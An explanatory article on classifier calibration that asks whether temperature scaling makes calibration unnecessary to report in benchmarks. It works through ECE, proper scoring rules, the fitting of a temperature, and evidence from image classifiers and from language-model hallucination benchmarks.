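# Does temperature scaling make calibration unimportant to benchmark?

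## Calibration and what temperature scaling does

Calibration is the agreement between a predictive model's confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. A classifier, which picks one option from a fixed list, usually outputs a probability for every option, and users read the highest as the model's confidence in its pick. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Many modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, mostly because they are too confident. The best-known remedy is to divide a trained model's raw scores by a single fitted number, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues named temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Because this takes so little work, some people infer that benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare their models, don't need to report calibration. Whether that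 follows depends on how temperature scaling changes a model's probabilities and what it needs in order to work.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The idea comes from weather forecasting. A dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain. Only a long run of days with that same forecast can show whether the number was any good, as Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, stress in their survey of the field. Guo and colleagues write the condition for a classifier as

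$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Y is the true class, Ŷ the class that the model picks and P̂ its confidence in that pick. In words: take all the cases in which the model's confidence is p, and the share of correct picks among them should be p. The probability runs over some population of cases, so a model is calibrated on that population, and nothing in the definition carries the property over to another one.

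This version covers only the top option, while a stricter one covers every option. If a model gives three species of iris probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, the stricter version requires the species to occur in those proportions among all flowers that receive those three numbers. Silva Filho and colleagues call the weaker condition confidence calibration and the stricter one multiclass calibration, and they complain that later authors have often overlooked how much weaker confidence calibration is.

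A reliability diagram shows how far a set of predictions departs from perfect calibration. To draw one, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, since the model is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

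The same diagram works for forecasts of a single event. Silva Filho and colleagues draw it for 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck tabulated in 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so that point is slightly above the line. Using only two bins hides most of the pattern, while using very many leaves too few forecasts in each bin to give a stable percentage. The diagram also doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases.

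### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin m, and acc and conf the share correct and the average confidence in that bin. Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy set of 30 predictions over three classes, which fall into four bins:

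| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30 = 6.35 / 30, or about 0.21, so confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average. Nearly all of this comes from the two middle bins. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both, though ECE doesn't show the direction of each gap. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the figure depends on the sample and on the bins.

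A model can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day has an ECE of zero, but her forecasts give no information about which days will be rainy. A second forecaster predicts either 90% or 10%, and it rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% of the days in the second. Her forecasts are useful, but her ECE is also zero, so distinguishing the two forecasters requires a different kind of score.

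### Log loss, the Brier score and refinement

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, 0.1 gives 2.30, and zero gives an infinite loss. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) introduced the Brier score for judging weather forecasts. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each class's probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). This original form runs from 0 to 2, although many authors now halve it. Evaluators average both scores over a test set, and lower is better.

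In the rainy-day example, the forecaster who always announces 50% gets a Brier score of 0.50 every day. The other forecaster gets 0.02 on the nine days in ten when the more likely outcome happens and 1.62 on the tenth, for an average of 0.18.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. They are also strictly proper, which means that no other forecast does as well. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that for yes-or-no events, it depends only on which side of one half the probability falls, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

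A proper score mixes two qualities, and it is possible to separate them exactly. Let S be the list of probabilities that the model outputs, Y the outcome, and C the actual class frequencies among all the cases that received the same S. Then

$$E[d(S,Y)] = E[d(S,C)] + E[d(C,Y)],$$

where d is the squared distance for the Brier score and a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss. The first term on the right is calibration error, the distance between what the model output and what happened in cases of that sort. The second is refinement error, the loss that remains even after C replaces S. It is small when the model's outputs separate the classes well, whatever numbers it attaches to them. Forecasters had long known this split for the Brier score, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to strictly proper scores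 with more than two outcomes.

Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three classes. The model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for four of the cases, of which three belong to the first class and one to the second, so C, the class proportions among cases with that output, is (0.75, 0.25, 0). It outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the other six, of which one belongs to the first class, three to the second and two to the third. The average Brier score is 0.71. Of this, 0.19 is calibration error, which would disappear if the model output C for each group. The other 0.52 is refinement error, which would remain because cases from different classes share the same output, and any remapping of that output would still give them all the same prediction.

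*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits refinement error, for any proper score, into uncertainty that no model could remove given the same inputs and a "grouping" term for information the model loses when it compresses an input into a score. In the ten-case example, the first part accounts for 0.45 of the 0.52 refinement error. The other 0.07 or so arises because the model gives the same output to two kinds of input whose class frequencies differ.

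The split also shows what a correction applied after training can achieve. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that calibration error equals the loss that the best possible correction of the outputs would remove, and refinement error equals the loss that would remain. No such correction can lower refinement error, and one that maps different outputs to different outputs leaves it unchanged (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). Temperature scaling is one-to-one in this way, so any improvement it makes in a proper score comes from reducing calibration error.

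### Dividing the logits by T

A neural classifier does not compute probabilities directly. For each of K options it first computes a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before that step:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of option k and $q_k$ its corrected probability. At T = 1 the formula gives back the model's original probabilities. Larger values flatten them, towards 1/K for every option as T grows without limit. Values below 1 sharpen them, until at the limit of zero the top option has all the probability.

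If a model gives three options logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials at T = 1 are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Suppose the model makes 100 predictions with these logits and 74 are right. Before scaling, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.936 − 0.74, or about 0.20. After scaling, the difference is 0.004.

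The predicted class is the same in both cases. Dividing the logits by a positive T leaves their order unchanged, exponentials preserve that order, and all the options share the same denominator. The option with the largest logit therefore has the largest probability at every T, so temperature scaling cannot change the model's accuracy. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) also prove a converse, that among corrections linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the model's predictions.

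### How T is fitted

An engineer fits T on a calibration set of labelled examples held back from training. The network's weights stay fixed. The engineer records the network's logits for each example and searches for the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the true labels.

The 100 predictions above can serve as a tiny calibration set. If the true answer was the second option in 16 of the 26 misses and the third option in the other 10, average log loss is 0.946 at T = 1, 0.746 at T = 2 and 0.783 at T = 3. A finer search puts the minimum at about T = 1.98. Guo and colleagues show that, at the minimum, the average logit of the true class must equal the average logit expected under the corrected probabilities. Here the true classes have an average logit of 0.74 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 3.12, and the expected average at T = 2 is 3.11, which is why the best T is so close to 2.

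The search is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, log loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum if the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. They also note that if the model gets every calibration example right, log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes all confidence to 100%. That would be appropriate for a model that never makes mistakes, but a perfect score on a small calibration set is more likely to be luck. As one safeguard, they mention forbidding values of T below 1.

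This example makes temperature scaling look better than real data would, because all 100 predictions have the same logits. An actual calibration set contains predictions at many levels of confidence, and the same T has to be used for all of them.

People who use language models know temperature as the setting that controls how random the generated text is. This sampling temperature uses the same arithmetic as temperature scaling, applied to the logits for the possible next words or word fragments. But users choose it by hand to get the sort of text they want, without using labelled data. Running a chatbot at a sampling temperature of 0.7 does not by itself make its estimates of how likely it is to be wrong any better or worse calibrated.

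### Descent from Platt scaling

Temperature scaling simplifies an older method. Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities, and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the scores into probabilities. In the version that Guo and colleagues describe for neural networks with two classes, the corrected probability is σ(az + b), where z is the logit, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and a and b are fitted by minimizing log loss on held-out data. Temperature scaling drops b and uses one slope, 1/T, for every class. Dropping b keeps the model's answers the same, because a shift can move a borderline case across 50% and change the answer. Mattei and Loureiro trace the one-number version back to a test of calibration for yes-or-no forecasts that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

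### What the method requires

Temperature scaling needs either the logits or the full list of class probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one is equivalent to scaling the logits. With more than two options, the top probability alone is not enough, because the correction depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options.

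Temperature scaling also needs labelled examples from outside the training data. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so a T fitted on them would reflect a higher accuracy than the model has on new cases.

Finally, the calibration set has to resemble the data on which people will use the model. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey in much the same way, allowing only for changes in how common each class is or how serious each kind of mistake is. The assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data on which a model or correction is used differ from the data on which it was fitted. This can happen when a hospital adopts a medical scan classifier that was developed on scans from different machines.

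In the example above, T = 2 suits the logits 4, 1 and 0 because it gives a confidence of 0.736, and 74 of 100 such predictions were right. If only 50 in 100 are right on the new data, confidence is still 0.736, which exceeds accuracy by 0.24. T stays at 2 until someone refits it on new labels.

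## The case that a cheap fix makes reporting unnecessary

The argument against reporting calibration is that it is easy to fix. Suppose a model's confidence runs 20 points too high, and an engineer can bring it down in under a second by dividing the logits by a constant. A published figure for that error then describes a problem that any careful user would correct. The same fix can't raise accuracy, because it doesn't change the model's answers. On this view, benchmarks should report what is hard to change and leave confidence to whoever deploys the model.

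This view has a strong form and a careful form. In the strong form, a benchmark doesn't need to report calibration, so its organizers can publish only accuracy. In the careful form, a benchmark should compare models' probabilities only after fitting a temperature to each model, because a comparison at T = 1 depends heavily on a setting that anyone can change. This takes more work than publishing accuracy alone, since organizers have to collect every model's logits, fit each temperature on labelled examples and publish a score for the corrected probabilities.

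### Who holds the view

Few authors argue in print that calibration need not be reported because recalibration is easy. The view seems to persist mostly as a habit among developers, who know that recalibration is easy and omit the calibration figure without defending the omission.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) come closest to making this case in print, in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. They think calibration metrics are useful during development for finding out whether a system needs a correction, much as learning curves help a developer spot overfitting. A miscalibrated system is very easy to improve with a correction fitted after training. If nobody can change the system, they write, "assessing and reporting calibration performance has no practical role." These claims leave little reason to publish a calibration figure, since a developer who can act on it should fix the model, and everyone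 else has no use for it.

Ferrer and Ramos want to replace the separate calibration figure with the average of a proper scoring rule, not with accuracy alone. The rule is applied to the probabilities that the system actually outputs, so it still penalizes overconfidence. They object to a separate calibration figure because a system can be perfectly calibrated and useless, like a forecaster who announces 50% every day. They also object to printing ECE next to the error rate, because if one system has the lower ECE and another the lower error rate, the two figures don't determine which to choose.

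Guo and colleagues do not assert the strong form either. They begin by arguing that a network should give a calibrated confidence with each prediction, so that a self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, or a hospital can pass a doubtful diagnosis to a doctor. They also reported ECE for every model they tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a recent teaching text, describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training, but it also prints code for measuring ECE alongside the code for fitting T.

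Some researchers defend the careful form of this argument. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) write in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that temperature scaling "is a must for a fair evaluation" of methods that combine several predictions.

### What one number did in 2017

Most of the confidence in temperature scaling comes from experiments by Guo and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on six datasets and text classifiers on four tasks, for 19 pairs of dataset and network. For each pair, they fitted several corrections on held-out examples and measured ECE on a separate test set, using 15 bins. The held-out set had 5,000 images for CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 classes, and 25,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Some of their results follow. The number after a network's name is its depth in layers.

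| Data | Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| 20 News (articles in 20 categories) | DAN-3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles in 8 topics) | DAN-3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

ECE fell in 18 of the 19 pairs, and after scaling none of the 15 image classifiers had an ECE above 2.35%. The exception was Reuters, where ECE was already below 1% and had little room to fall. The 20 News result supports this view less well, since half of the original ECE remained after scaling.

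More flexible corrections did not do much better. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, so the correction was almost the same as using a single T. Matrix scaling lets every class's logit affect every other's, which takes 10,000 multipliers for 100 classes. It overfit the small held-out set and raised the ECE of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration in these networks is "intrinsically low dimensional," meaning that most of the error came from logits that were all too large by about the same factor.

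Their paper also claims that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks, but in its table temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in only 10 of the 15 image pairs, and in none of the four text pairs. On photographs of cars, for example, histogram binning (replacing each confidence with the share correct among similar held-out predictions) reached 1.74%, against 2.35% for temperature scaling. The margins are mostly small, and for the argument it is enough that a correction requiring very little compute comes close to the best one available.

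Temperature scaling takes negligible compute. Guo and colleagues found the best T in about 10 iterations of a standard optimizer, a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. The main alternative is to change how the network trains, for instance with a loss that discourages overconfidence. *h-calibration* (2025) notes that this requires retraining the model and that researchers disagree about how well such methods work.

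These figures are dated. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, notes that newer networks are often better calibrated without correction than the older models behind much of this literature, and that overconfidence is not always the main problem. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 16.53% as typical of current models. A defender of the strong form could add that smaller errors leave benchmarks even less to report.

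### Why one number can be enough

The way networks train gives some reason to expect this kind of error. Once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, most easily by making its logits larger. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Over one stretch of training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on the test set got worse because its confidence became a less accurate estimate of how often it was right.

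In one simple case it is possible to prove that a single number removes all of the calibration error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier gives each input a logit s. Within each class, s then follows a bell curve, with an average of m for one class and −m for the other and the same variance v for both. Comparing the heights of the two curves at s gives the true log-odds:

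$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=-1\mid s)} = \frac{(s+m)^2-(s-m)^2}{2v} = \frac{2m}{v}\,s$$

The classifier treats s as the log-odds, so its log-odds are wrong by the same factor at every level of confidence. Dividing s by T = v/(2m) corrects all of its probabilities at once. If m is 4 and v is 16, T is 2. An input with a logit of 4 belongs to the first class 88% of the time, but the uncorrected model's probability is 98%. About 16% of the classifier's answers are wrong both before and after the correction.

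Small changes to this case break the result. If one class is nine times as common as the other, the true log-odds gain a constant of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). Dividing by T cannot add a constant, so the correction also needs the offset b from Platt scaling. With more than two classes, Berta and colleagues say the equivalent result requires matrix scaling, the method that overfitted badly on CIFAR-100. The logits of a real network also need not follow bell curves. The proof gives conditions under which one number is enough, but only experiments can show how closely real networks meet them.

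### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Berta and colleagues propose using temperature scaling to decide when to stop training, as well as to fix a finished model. Developers often stop at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest loss on validation data. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, which usually reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total is usually best for neither. Since scaling can remove calibration error later, they suggest choosing the epoch by refinement error alone. To do this, a developer fits T after every epoch and keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss after scaling.

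They tested the idea on two image networks, training each ten times on each of three datasets. Choosing the epoch this way gave a lower test loss than choosing it by ordinary validation loss and then scaling, and did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy. They also tried it on tabular datasets, with two kinds of neural network and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were noisy. In their simulations of logistic regression, the method cut the final loss by as much as 25% when the two errors reached their lowest points far apart.

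This is perhaps the best argument against scoring raw probabilities. A developer who follows the recipe may deliberately keep a version with a worse loss at T = 1 because it will have a better loss after scaling, as happens in the training run that Berta and colleagues use as their main example. A benchmark that used the logits at T = 1 would mark the model down for an unfinished state that its developer never meant anyone to use. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overfit a small validation set and that temperature scaling may work less well outside neural networks.

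### Rankings before and after scaling

If probabilities will be rescaled before use, comparing models on their raw probabilities can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident, while model B is right 75% of the time and always 75% confident. Before scaling (T = 1), average log loss is 0.93 for A and 0.56 for B, so B looks far better. Dividing A's logits by about 3.3 lowers its confidence to 80% and its log loss to 0.50. B is already calibrated and stays at 0.56, so A is the better choice for anyone who can fit a temperature.

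The CIFAR-100 results in the table above show the same kind of reversal. The small LeNet has a much lower ECE than ResNet-110 before scaling but a higher ECE afterward. ResNet-110 is the more accurate network both before and after scaling.

Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing methods by log-likelihood at poorly chosen temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. Log-likelihood is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Their clearest example involves deep ensembles, which average the probabilities that several independently trained networks assign to the same image. Test-time augmentation also averages over several altered copies of the image. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 networks, adding this augmentation lowered the ensemble's log-likelihood at T = 1. With fitted temperatures, the version with augmentation scored higher, so a researcher who looked only at the unscaled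 scores would have discarded the better method.

Scaling also narrowed the gap between conventional and Bayesian neural networks. Bayesian networks average their predictions over many plausible settings of the network's weights, and part of their appeal is that they are supposed to give better probabilities. On three of the architectures that Ashukha and colleagues tested, conventional networks matched several kinds of Bayesian network in most cases once each method had its own temperature.

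They therefore recommend the calibrated log-likelihood, which they define as the log-likelihood at the best temperature. Computing it doesn't require a separate calibration set. An evaluator randomly splits the test set in half, fits the temperature T on each half and uses it to score the other, then averages the results over five such splits. Benchmark organizers already have the labels this requires.

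One finding from Ashukha and colleagues could help the strong form of the case. Across their models, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling (T = 1) and above 0.95 after it. If the scaled log-likelihood follows accuracy that closely, leaving it out of a table of accuracies loses less information. But even when the correlation is high across a wide range of models, two models of similar accuracy can still differ meaningfully in log-likelihood, and users often have to choose between such models. Ashukha and colleagues also restrict their claims to in-domain data, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and don't claim that a fitted temperature would fix the ranking on other data.

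### Training methods look more alike after scaling

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, provide a useful test of how much difference remains, because they were trying to show the value of calibrating during training. Their method adjusts label smoothing, which replaces the 100% on each training label with something slightly lower, so as to reduce calibration error on held-out data. They compared two versions of it with six other ways of training, on ten pairs of dataset and network, and ran everything three times. The averages for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 were:

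| Training method | Error rate | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log loss | 21.99% | 17.19% | 3.37% | 2.03 |
| Brier score as the loss | 25.36% | 5.94% | 3.65% | 1.13 |
| Log loss with a calibration penalty | 22.59% | 11.96% | 2.91% | 1.47 |
| Focal loss (less weight on easy examples) | 22.48% | 6.84% | 3.69% | 1.13 |
| Focal loss, adapted to each example | 22.17% | 6.67% | 3.54% | 1.17 |
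| Fixed label smoothing | 22.13% | 9.69% | 5.08% | 1.10 |
| Adjusted smoothing, one value | 23.90% | 6.59% | 6.48% | 1.03 |
| Adjusted smoothing, one value per class | 24.05% | 4.78% | 4.18% | 1.03 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, narrows the ECE gap between the best and worst of the eight methods from 12.4 percentage points to 3.6. Standard training, which has the lowest error rate, moves from last place to second. Smoothing with one value per class drops from first to sixth. A reader who chose it for its unscaled ECE would give up about two percentage points of accuracy compared with standard training, and would also have worse calibration after scaling.

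Temperature scaling also narrowed the range on the other data, from 1.23–4.36% to 1.10–1.49% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and from 3.34–16.96% to 2.73–5.08% on newsgroup posts. Bohdal and colleagues say in their appendix that after scaling "all methods perform more similarly."

The methods are more similarly calibrated after scaling, but the worst ECE in the table is still more than twice the best, and the variation between runs was too small to easily explain that difference. These results are good evidence against ranking models by uncorrected ECE. They are weaker evidence for not reporting calibration at all, because a reader who saw only the error rates could not tell which methods would have an ECE of 3% after scaling and which would have 6%.

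Other researchers have found the same pattern. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang, Feng and Zhang in which changing the training loss improved calibration before a correction but not after it. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) covers networks that predict quantities instead of classes, which need corrections other than temperature scaling. After such a correction, no regularization method (a change to training meant to prevent overfitting) significantly improved calibration, and these methods tended to worsen other scores.

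*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compares the forecasts of four language models not trained for the task with those of three that were. A correction with two fitted parameters lowered the Brier score by between 0.077 and 0.102 for the untrained models, and by at most 0.007 for the trained ones. This removed most of the untrained models' disadvantage on that score, which suggests that much of the trained models' apparent advantage in forecasting was better calibration.

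### The argument in four premises

All this evidence supports parts of the view, but the strong form needs the parts to hold together. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. One fitted number removes the calibration error.
2. Whoever deploys the model can fit that number cheaply.
3. The fitted value holds in use.
4. Once each model has its own temperature, no difference in calibration that matters remains between models.

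If this argument holds, a benchmark can omit calibration without depriving its readers of anything they need. A more careful version is easier to defend, because the benchmark's organizers can fit each model's temperature on the benchmark's own data and rank the models fairly on that data, even if later users can't do the same. The ranking is still only useful to people whose data resemble the benchmark's.

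The 2017 experiments most directly support the premise that one number removes the error, at least when error is measured as the average gap between top confidence and accuracy. Even by that measure, temperature scaling left half the error on 20 News. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) lists several experiments in which changes to training did better than temperature scaling alone, and examines which data distributions make it provably fail. Testing the premise requires checking for errors that a single temperature leaves uncorrected, including those that an average over all predictions would hide.

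Temperature scaling takes under a second to compute, but collecting the labels it needs may take weeks. Guo and colleagues used labelled images that came with their datasets. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which corrects the confidence of language models that label social science data, set aside 1,000 labelled examples for each of nine datasets. The study of scientific forecasts mentioned above needed labels from the same field as the forecasts, and therefore describes the correction as "not a deployable method." The person fitting T also needs logits, or a full list of probabilities, and the ability to change the model's output. Bohdal and colleagues give the example of a model on an embedded device, which nobody can update once a user has it. How easy the fix is also depends on whether it can be applied to generated text, including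 text from models trained to give the answers people prefer, and to closed models, whose owners often withhold the logits.

The 2017 experiments relied on the assumption that the fitted temperature holds in use, and Ashukha and colleagues left shifted data out of their study. Ferrer and Ramos warn that a mismatch between the calibration set and the data in use appears to hurt calibration more than it hurts a model's ability to tell classes apart. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites Ovadia and colleagues (2019) for the finding that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong once the data shift. Experiments are needed to tell whether a fitted temperature still works after such a shift. The premise that it does has the least support of the four from the evidence so far.

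The claim that no important difference remains between models after scaling has better support, from the reversal on ImageNet and from the training methods whose results became more similar after scaling. The claim also depends on the choice of score, because two models can have the same ECE after scaling and still differ in refinement, which accuracy only partly measures. Testing it therefore requires deciding which calibration figure a benchmark should report, and whether to compute it before scaling, after scaling or both.

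## The case for reporting, and what benchmarks have done

Ferrer and Ramos see no practical use for a calibration figure when nobody can change the system. People who want benchmarks to report calibration reply that a user who can't change a model can still choose a different one. Most users take a language model as its developer shipped it. They have no labelled examples from their own work to fit a temperature, and often no access to the logits. They can compare models, but only on properties that somebody has measured and published. Advocates of reporting add that developers work hardest on what leaderboards score, so they are likely to neglect any property that leaderboards leave out.

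### Choosing between models of similar accuracy

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) make the argument about users in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models. Their benchmark asks each model 6,000 factual questions and allows it to decline. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing. The Omniscience Index is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. They also publish a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined or got partly right.

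These figures are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each model gives. In the table, the wrong answers and index values for the last three models are calculated from their published accuracy and hallucination rates. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the calculation works backward from its published index of 4.8.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
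|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gives about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. Claude 4.5 Haiku answers fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still gets a better index score, because it usually declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool.

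The benchmark does not measure calibration directly, since it does not require models to give probabilities. But a model can decline to answer at the right times only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be wrong, and a model that overestimates its chances of being right will answer too often.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument about developers. It uses "hallucinations" to mean plausible false statements. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

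Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model thinks its best answer has probability p of being right, it can expect p points for answering and zero for abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it scores higher than a model that always says "I don't know".

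The *Nature* paper gives a real case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions as written and then with an added instruction to make a best guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
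| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the original questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It therefore scored lower on the original questions because it left more of them unanswered, not because it was less able to answer them.

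Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a reply with factual errors.

Their remedy in the 2025 paper is to state a confidence target t with each question and to take t/(1 − t) points off for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

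$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance it loses 0.6 points.

Overconfidence can lower a model's score under this scoring. If a model assigns an answer an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 60%, it will answer, because the expected gain at 80% is 0.2 points, but it will lose 0.6 points on average. Temperature scaling could prevent that loss by lowering the 80% to 60%, so that the model declines to answer. The same correction would not change the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard, because it leaves every answer as it was.

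Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target, whatever that target is. An evaluator can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across several targets, without asking the model for a probability.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues test whether stating the rule changes what a leaderboard rewards. They applied a simple method of reducing hallucinations to four models on SimpleQA. With this method, a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell below gives the score without the method and then with it. The penalty in the last column is one point per wrong answer.

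| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have a reason to leave it out. It raised every score when the rule was stated. The middle column is less convincing because it tests a different method. A model told to guess can't abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead.

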